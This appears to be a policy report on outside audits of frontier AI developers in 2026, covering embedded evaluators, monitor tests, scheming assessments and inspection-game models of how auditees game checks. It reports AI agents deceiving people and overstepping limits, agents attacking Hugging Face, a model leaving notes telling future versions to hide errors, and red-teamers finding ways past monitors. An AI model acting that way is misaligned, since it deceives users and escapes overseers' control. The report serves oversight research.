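- In a data inspection, the assessor examines the training material and the model's attempts at its training tasks. This can show whether training actually rewarded scheming, which a separate test cannot establish.
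- In a process review, the assessor reads a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. A developer that keeps correcting suspicious-looking reasoning may end up teaching the model to hide it, even if each correction was sensible.

The main drawback is the exposure of trade secrets. Some of these, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so the developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. A design idea that fits in a few sentences is harder to protect because an assessor can easily remember it, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with data from a short stretch of training in which the model's behaviour changed sharply.

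Apollo does not expect these assessments to delay releases, because they can run alongside training. A developer would still have to provide staff and records for them. By contrast, each extra day spent testing a final checkpoint usually postpones the launch. Gomez and colleagues caution that model-level audits may be infeasible when a developer is rapidly changing an unreleased model.

There is also no proven method for this kind of testing. Apollo acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments, so it is unclear how to test for one even with full access. Without an established method, developers have little reason to open their training runs to assessors, but assessors can't develop the method without that access. In the worked example's terms, k is unknown for this testing. Apollo intends to perform these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for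 them.

Even so, the proposal is a reasonable use of some of the time set aside for loss of control. When another day of ordinary tests would reduce harm very little, an auditor loses little by trying a method that might detect more. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, covers training, evaluations and internal use. But starting earlier is not enough by itself. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

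### Reviewing the company instead of each release

METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that, for risks from misalignment, regular assessments of companies look much more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. METR had just reviewed the most capable internal models at four developers, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them.

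That review concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. The second conclusion depends on the company's ability to investigate as well as the model's skill, so tests of the model alone could not have supported it.

Regular reviews also make room for slow work, which short audits neglect. Gomez and colleagues report that major releases come about 110 days apart, so a developer has roughly three a year. If an auditor had 30 days before each release, the best split in the original example would be 6 days for cyber, 20 for biology and only 4 for loss of control. A yearly review could combine the loss-of-control work for all three releases. Much of the evidence about monitoring and past incidents would still be relevant to the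 next model, whereas a test of one model's abilities may not be.

A regular review can quickly become outdated, because a developer could finish a much more capable model the week after the auditor leaves. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so it did not intend its reassuring conclusion to hold for long. An audit before release gives the auditor more influence than a regular review, because a bad result can still stop the launch.

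Release remains an important time to test for misuse, because opening a model to the public greatly increases the number of people who could use it for an attack, and the developer may have finished the public safeguards only shortly before. Auditors can therefore tie misuse tests to releases and conduct loss-of-control reviews on a regular schedule. A very large jump in ability would still justify bringing the next review forward.

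### Triggers and expiry

AISI suggested that new tests could be triggered when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release, or when the product changes in a major way, such as by adding web search, a longer memory for text or a service that lets customers train the model further. Outside developments could also trigger tests, because the release of better software for running AI agents may make an existing model more capable even if its developer has changed nothing.

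An audit conclusion should state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version, the safety settings, how users reach the model, and which changes would require another review. A significant change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. Organisations with information security certification must already maintain their controls continuously, and aviation companies must seek an amendment to their approval if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements. A simpler option is to give the certificate a fixed expiry date.

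A finding should expire sooner if what it describes changes faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding about a model has a 10% chance of becoming invalid each month, and a finding about governance has a 2% chance. To keep each finding at least 80% likely to be valid, the auditor would have to renew the model finding every two months and the governance finding about every eleven. A yearly audit would be nearly frequent enough for the governance finding, but the model finding would have only a 28% chance of still being valid after a year.

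Reviews on fixed dates are easy to enforce but can miss a sudden change. Reviews triggered by events can happen sooner, but someone has to notice the event and decide whether it is large enough to require one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. They also warn auditors not to overreact, since AI systems change far more often than most regulated products. Reviewing every new setting would leave auditors no time for deeper work. Brundage and colleagues want developers to report upcoming changes, which works only if the developer recognises which changes are important and is willing to disclose them. Automated monitoring would reduce this reliance on developers.

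A finding can also become invalid because the test itself was faulty. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* considers what happens if an evaluator discovers three months later that it set up a test incorrectly. Anthropic provided a practical example in the summer of 2026, when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real computer systems.

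Auditors need a record of the model version and test settings for every run so that they can reopen only the findings affected by a fault. If a fault affected 5 of 40 cyber exercises, an auditor with this record could repeat just those 5 instead of repeating all 40 or withdrawing the conclusion.

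## How testing was allocated in the audits of 2026

Most of the deeper outside assessments of frontier developers in 2026 dealt with loss of control, and METR took part in most of those. In the spring, METR worked mainly with models and information that companies had agreed to share. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside teams work inside their companies for weeks or months.

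### One review of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared non-public information about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress. The assessment window lasted four weeks. METR grouped its evidence by whether it concerned internal agents' means, motive or opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

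METR judged the agents' means using four of its own benchmarks and two others. It also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did well when progress was easy to check, and worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

To judge agents' motives, METR collected incidents from published reports and companies' private disclosures, along with cases of cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' inclination to misbehave. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

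The evidence on opportunity depended most on the companies. METR concluded that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the reasoning could be a poor guide to what its model was doing. METR also measured how the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning. These tests show how much a model needs its reasoning, but not how the company trained that reasoning, so METR had to rely on the companies' statements about training.

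No company had the right to approve the public report. This was not yet the norm. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the four companies could, however, redact or anonymise its non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the exercise without any public notice. A fifth company could therefore have joined and left after a bad result without readers knowing.

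### Testing monitors and reviewing arguments

One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's internal agents. The researcher played the role of a misbehaving model and found several new vulnerabilities, though METR judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. An Anthropic employee had initiated this work separately, and METR used the results in its report on four companies. METR had hands-on evidence about monitoring from only one of the four, and it hoped to arrange similar exercises elsewhere.

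OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises. The researchers also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

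METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It published a review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, reviews of the sections on automated research in May and November, and a review of a section on misalignment in October. In such reviews, the auditor examines the developer's argument, for example by checking whether the developer gave enough information to support each major claim.

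METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey on the use of models inside the company. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. A review like this can find gaps in an argument with little effort, but it is less likely to reveal that staff answered the survey carelessly or that an internal test was badly built.

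### An investigation that relied on AI agents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They first had two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and two further invitations brought the total to six. This gave them at most 18 person-days at OpenAI, not counting any work elsewhere.

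The three had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said that people lacked good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

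AI agents let an auditor cover all the records, but the chance of finding a problem depends on how well the agents read. The auditor can check this by rereading a random sample of the records the agents passed. Suppose agents read 10,000 records and pass 9,800. If the auditor rereads 59 of the passed records and finds nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agents missed a problem in fewer than 5% of them, which could still be as many as 490 records. Rereading 299 and finding nothing would lower that limit to about 98. Either result would help the auditor judge how common a behaviour was, but neither would rule out a single decisive message that the agents had misread.

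Adding known problems to the records would measure more directly how well the agents detect problems. A second agent would be quick to run but would help less if it used the same model as the first, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI provided the model credits that METR used, which also raises a question about independence.

The table compares the finished engagements, all of which mainly concerned loss of control.

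| Engagement | Subject | Staff and time | Access | Auditor's own work | Evidence from the company | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Rogue deployments at four companies | Four-week window | Internal models and written reasoning | Six benchmarks, eight challenges | Model design, training, internal use and monitoring | No company approval; redactions and silent exit allowed |
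| Monitoring test at Anthropic | Monitoring of internal agents | One person, three weeks | Internal systems | Attempts to defeat monitors | Information about the monitoring set-up | Public findings |
| Monitoring test at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents, some staff | Attempts to defeat monitors | Statement that it had fixed the flaws | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not reveal redactions |
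| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Sabotage, misalignment, automated research | One review per report or section | Reports and some non-public evidence | Assessment of the argument | Internal tests, monitoring and survey | Public reviews |
| Hugging Face investigation | Behaviour of agents in the attack | Three people, six days on site | Material about the incident | Analysis with AI agents | The material itself | Public report |

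### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

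METR is in the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

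Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate models, attack them and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but that the two companies were still working out the details. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

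### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task and different terms.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may review selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and may use some of their own tests and software. They can ask for more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant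 it.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this arrangement to contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation than to an independent check, because Goodfire will help improve the models it examines.

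The next table lists the engagements that were under way or agreed by late November 2026. Its entries describe what the parties plan to do, and the results may cover less.

| Engagement | Subject | Size | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Close to an employee's, with exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
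| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | One chapter of a risk report | Lowest tier | Needs approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red teaming, safeguards | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years | More limited than METR's so far | More limited than METR's so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Scheming | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
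| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour and monitoring | One large training run at first | Saved versions of the model, training and monitoring records | Reports to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment evaluations | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected evaluations | Own report; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Embedded researchers | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI; some findings public |

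### Apollo's four claims about scheming

Apollo's assessment starts from statements that evidence could refute. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive to subvert.
2. Models do not resort to subversion even under demanding tests and red teaming.
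3. No model has tried it while in use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the claim about training, Apollo can examine the training data, the model's rewards and its reasoning at the time. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example, from OpenAI's published findings, of what such records can reveal. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor who found such instructions would look for the rewards that had encouraged them.

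To test the claim about evaluations, Apollo can send its own prompts to versions of the model saved during training. A clean result would be weak evidence by itself, because the model may have recognised the test. Evidence about training rewards helps because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability. A log with no recorded attempts is weak evidence that none occurred if the monitors would have missed them. If monitors noticed half of all attempts, for example, two independent attempts would both go unnoticed a quarter of the time. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims, so that it can weigh the log and the monitors' reliability together.

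OpenAI limits this work to agreed models, periods and questions, and may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed not to hide data merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to approved employees and cannot freely publish what they say. If the agreed scope leaves out an important training period, every record Apollo sees could support the claim about training, and Apollo could still be wrong about the model.

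### METR's October proposal

METR published a proposal on 14 October for assessing the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause, including agents built on unreleased models. Mother Jones reports that METR wants outside researchers to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. An evaluator who saw a model misbehave could then recreate the situation and change one condition at a time to find the cause, instead of having to guess at much of this from prompts alone.

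In the proposal, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. These terms would let readers see what the auditor could not examine. Readers of METR's spring report could not always see this, because of undisclosed exits and redactions.

OpenAI accepted a narrower version of METR's proposal, as it acknowledged in a footnote. In the first phase, METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learned from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and repeat its searches, analyses and elicitation experiments as it learns more. It can sample saved versions of the model, the model's attempts at tasks and the records of OpenAI's monitors. The two have also agreed in principle to another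 assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, although its scope was still under discussion in November.

Studying one large run in depth is a reasonable use of a small team, particularly if the largest run also produces the most capable model. But METR can infer little from the result about smaller runs, in which OpenAI may have used different rewards. It would need to sample those runs too to draw conclusions about OpenAI's training in general.

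### Which risk areas received the testing

Ten of the twelve engagements in the two tables mainly concern loss of control. SecureBio's review is the only one devoted to chemical and biological weapons, and Accenture's work covers models more generally. None is mainly about model theft or social effects such as emotional dependence.

The tables understate the testing for misuse, because much of it happens in short evaluations before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and offensive cybersecurity. Outside cyber testing continued in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond a test's intended boundaries.

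Even so, the difference in time is large. Apollo's pilot could provide up to 24 person-months, or about 500 working days. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model earlier in the year. Four days are too few for a human uplift study, though more days do not necessarily mean a better test.

Coverage is also uneven within loss of control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends starting with three subjects: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. The 2026 engagements repeatedly examined monitoring and alignment. The test at Anthropic included some security systems, but no engagement made agents' permissions its main subject. This gap is significant because an agent with few permissions can do little harm even if the monitors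 miss it.

### What decided the allocation

Risk explains part of this pattern. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could cause harm outside a company before the model's public release, and OpenAI chose to focus its first assessments on training and internal use. But METR had begun its four-company review months before the attack, and concern about biological weapons did not lead to a comparable programme of embedded work.

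The allocation also depended on the auditors' expertise. METR and Apollo specialise in autonomous capabilities, deception and control, so OpenAI largely decided what they would test when it chose them. They could not simply move staff to biology if testing for loss of control took less time than expected.

Funding affected who could take part. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to send teams into companies without charging them. But funding alone did not determine access. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, yet in October Accenture had less access than METR.

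Access had the most direct effect on what auditors could examine. The four-company report covered developers that volunteered, and OpenAI's assessors can study only what the company agrees to show them. Developers therefore decided which questions auditors could pursue and how far, while expertise and funding determined which organisations were available. The public explanations refer to risk in general terms. They do not estimate how much harm problems could cause or how likely tests are to detect them, and both estimates are needed to allocate testing by expected reduction in harm.

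That rule would also give less time to loss of control if the tests for it were poor at finding problems. The 2026 allocation is easier to defend as a way to develop better methods. Apollo and METR are trying forms of evidence that outsiders have rarely had, and they may learn which forms help detect problems. If the second round of assessments is no better at finding problems than the first, some of the time given to loss of control would be better spent on biology or security.

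### Payment and independence

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and model tokens. Transluce is also unpaid for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Apollo Research says its rules bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

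Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee can satisfy the condition on payment, but it would still give Accenture a reason to want the contract renewed.

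Unpaid evaluators can have similar reasons for caution. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the four-company review. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. AFP reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic employees and investors. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, which addresses concerns about payment but not about personal ties. Assigning some reviews to organisations with different funders and social circles would be a better response, but it would require more evaluators than the field now has.

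### The dispute over adequacy

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic itself uses for its evaluators. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with employee-level access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

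The two views are compatible. Six people may be enough to test a few important claims about alignment in depth, and their access lets them choose those claims better than an outsider could. They are too few to support a conclusion about the whole company, particularly if AI agents have to do much of the reading. Krell's advice to treat the findings as pilot results is sound, and adding evaluators as models become more capable would partly address his objection.

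Most of the criticism of OpenAI concerns access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

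A list of approved contacts is a problem even if everyone tells the truth. Employees can help an auditor find blind spots, as Von Arx noted, and the person who knows about one may not be on the list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. That helps an auditor who already knows whom to ask for, but it helps less when an employee wants to raise an unexpected problem, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on the list.

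Developers also have real secrets to protect. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may work for several competing companies. Anthropic also fears that some published details could help malicious actors. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels to limit who knows what. But METR also reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

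These concerns justify controlled devices, separate teams and narrow redactions. They are a weaker reason to bar Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, since some results could be published without revealing how a model works. OpenAI will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the findings can still influence the company. But the public will learn nothing from the assessment about internal-only models, even though their internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

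OpenAI also says that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. This is a fair defence of a first round, but GovAI had already recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions, which will let outsiders judge whether the second round is more open.

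## Choosing tests when the developer can anticipate them

OpenAI and Apollo agreed on the scope of their pilot in advance, so OpenAI knows what Apollo will not examine. An honest developer has no use for this knowledge, but one that wants to save time can work carefully where it expects tests and cut corners elsewhere. A fixed, known audit plan therefore moves corner-cutting to the untested areas.

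Under the Clean Air Act, for example, some US air pollution monitors run only once every six days, on a predictable schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) has since linked intermittent monitoring to underreported pollution. Zou could use satellite data to measure pollution on unmonitored days, but an AI auditor rarely has an independent measure of the areas it leaves untested.

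### A worked case with two risk areas

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee with a reason to break the rules each respond to what the other is likely to do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from work on arms control in the 1960s to later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental monitoring.

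Suppose a developer can cut corners in its own evaluations in area A, where it gains 4, or in area B, where it gains 2. If the auditor catches it, the developer loses 6 and keeps none of the gain. The auditor has time for one test, which always finds any violation in the area tested.

If the auditor always tests A, the developer cuts corners in B and gains 2. Alternating between A and B each year doesn't help, because the developer knows which area is next. The auditor has to choose at random, testing A with probability p and B otherwise. The developer's average gain from cutting corners is then:

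- in A: 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p
- in B: 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6

The developer gains from cutting corners in A only if p, the probability that the auditor tests A rather than B, is below 0.40, and gains from cutting corners in B only if p is above 0.75. Any p from 0.40 to 0.75 therefore deters both, so the auditor could choose between A and B by tossing a coin.

The auditor can publish the probability but has to keep the result of the draw secret until the developer can no longer react to it. If the auditor announces a month ahead that it will test A, the developer can repair its work in A and leave B as it is. In an AI audit, the draw could take place after the developer has handed over its finished results for both areas.

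### What weak tests and weak penalties cost

For each area, the chance of detection that removes the incentive to cut corners is:

chance of detection needed = gain / (gain + loss if caught)

This gives 40% for A and 25% for B, or 65% in total. If a test catches a violation only with probability d, the auditor has to test each area more often to reach the same chance of detection. That takes 0.65/d tests per audit on average, so one test per audit is enough only if d is at least 0.65. If d is 0.5, the auditor needs 1.3 tests on average, testing A in 80% of audits and B in 50%. If d is below 0.4, even testing A in every audit is not enough, and the auditor has to add another test that can catch what the first one misses.

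The table shows how the penalty changes the result. Its figures are illustrative.

| Loss if caught | Detection needed in A | Detection needed in B | Average tests if d = 1 | Average tests if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 14% | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 40% | 25% | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 57% | 40% | 0.97 | One test per area is too weak for A |

Halving the power of the tests doubles the number of tests needed, and halving the penalty from 6 to 3 raises that number by about half. When nobody is trying to evade the tests, an auditor may do best by spending less time on an area where tests work poorly. If the developer is strategic, doing so would encourage violations in that area.

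*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for data protection audits. An auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, so the chance of catching a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 68.6%. The paper recommends raising the detection rate with automated checks, or concentrating the checks where faults are likely. The 68.6% holds only if the auditor picks a new random sample of controls each year. If the auditor checks the same 8 every time, a company that knows this can neglect the other 12 indefinitely. Targeted checks should therefore still give every control some chance of being selected.

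### Committing to a random plan

The worked case assumes that the auditor sticks to its announced probability. If it can't commit, it will want to skip costly tests whenever it expects good behaviour, and the developer can exploit this. Papers such as *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) model this situation as a simultaneous game. That paper concerns audits of whether AI operators properly remove data from their models. The audits are unannounced, so neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

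Suppose that, in area A alone, a test costs the auditor 1 and catching a violation is worth 10 to it. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the auditor tests 40% of the time and the developer violates 10% of the time, the rate at which a test's average benefit equals its cost. If the penalty doubles from 6 to 12, the auditor tests only 25% of the time, but the developer still violates 10% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the inspection game's "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it cites, higher penalties reduced inspections, but offenders also responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

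The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit in advance to how often it will test. If it commits to testing at least 40% of the time, the developer gains nothing from a violation. An AI auditor could do this by writing the probabilities into its contract and using a random draw that others can verify afterwards. An auditor that may drop tests when its staff are busy has not made this commitment.

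Repeated audits create another difficulty, because the developer can count the visits. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended a classic model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. With one inspection left and n periods to go, the inspector's best probability of inspecting now is:

1 / (n + b)

Here b is the penalty divided by the gain from a violation, and n is at least 2. If only one period remains, the inspector can simply inspect it.

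Suppose an auditor has one visit to make in four quarters, and the penalty equals the gain. The formula gives a 1 in 5 chance of a visit in the first quarter. If the auditor has not yet visited, the chance is 1 in 4 in the second quarter, 1 in 3 in the third, and certain in the fourth. At the start of the year, the chance of a visit is therefore 20% for each of the first three quarters and 40% for the last.

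If the auditor commits to these odds, the developer follows the rules until the auditor has left, then breaks them. It gets that opportunity 60% of the time. To deter violations all year, the auditor would need a 50% chance of visiting in every quarter, regardless of earlier visits, which means two visits a year on average. A single annual audit cannot deter violations all year, even on a secret date, unless the auditor keeps the right to return.

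Commitment still helps when inspections are too few to deter every violation. Maschler showed this for an earlier version of the game, and von Stengel extended the result to several violations with different rewards. In the four-quarter example, if the auditor loses half as much from a caught violation as from an uncaught one, commitment lowers the auditor's expected loss from 0.86 to 0.60 times the loss from an uncaught violation. The best inspection odds also don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because an auditor usually doesn't know that number.

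In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) studied an auditor who can check one of many targets, such as a hospital looking for staff who misuse patient records. The auditor publishes the probability of checking each target and sets the punishment. Harsh punishment also does harm, for example by creating a fearful workplace. Blocki and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal plan, and they argue that an audit plan, like a good encryption method, should work even when everyone knows it. An outside AI auditor has less control than the hospital because it usually cannot set the penalty.

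The auditors' expertise also limits what a random draw of tests can achieve. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models inspectors who can each check only certain targets, since a human auditor may lack the skill or authority to check others. An AI audit team without a biologist has almost no chance of finding a subtle flaw in a biology evaluation, even if the draw selects that evaluation, and the developer can see this from the list of team members.

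Most of this classic work also assumes that an inspector who looks in the right place always finds the violation, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls "perfect capture". Tests of AI models are far less reliable than that.

### Gaming a series of reports

Three papers from 2026 examine cases in which the auditee can also shape what the auditor sees. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. In audited rounds, the auditor learns the true score r and flags the report if the gap between the two is larger than chance would explain:

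allowed gap = 1.96 × √(r̂(1 − r̂) / n)

Here r̂ is the reported score and n is the number of cases it is based on. The table shows how five ways of gaming the reports fared when the company knew the auditor would check every third round. Each figure is an average of 30 runs, and a run without detection counts as 12 rounds.

| Strategy | What the company does | Rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
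| Drift | Adds 0.05 to every score | 2.0 |
| Cherry-pick | Reports the highest of five noisy estimates | 2.7 |
| Delay | Reports the score from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Attrition | Cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 when the score is low, and adds 0.05 | Never detected |
| Off-audit drift | Adds 0.05 only in rounds without an audit | Never detected |

Attrition works because a smaller sample widens the allowed gap. At a score of 0.5, the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.031 with 1,000 cases but 0.098 with 100. An exaggeration of 0.05 therefore looks like chance in the smaller sample. More frequent audits would not help. Air monitoring may be a parallel, since regulators there tolerate some missing data. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a way to detect whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air.

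Burnat and Davidson compared the periodic audits with four other policies:

- A single audit, in a known round, took 5.0 rounds to detect drift.
- Four randomly chosen rounds reduced this to 1.3, but off-audit drift still escaped because the company knew which rounds they were.
- A minimum sample of 500 cases exposed attrition at the first audit. It would also flag an honest company that had only a small number of cases.
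- Escalation started with an audit every fourth round and switched to auditing every round after a suspicious gap. It took 4.0 rounds to detect drift but halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with periodic audits. It never reacted to off-audit drift, because the audited rounds looked perfect.

When the random schedule was kept secret, a company could no longer avoid detection by drifting only when it was not being audited. A company that exaggerated in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed the schedule was caught after 2.1. The auditor detected both in all 30 runs.

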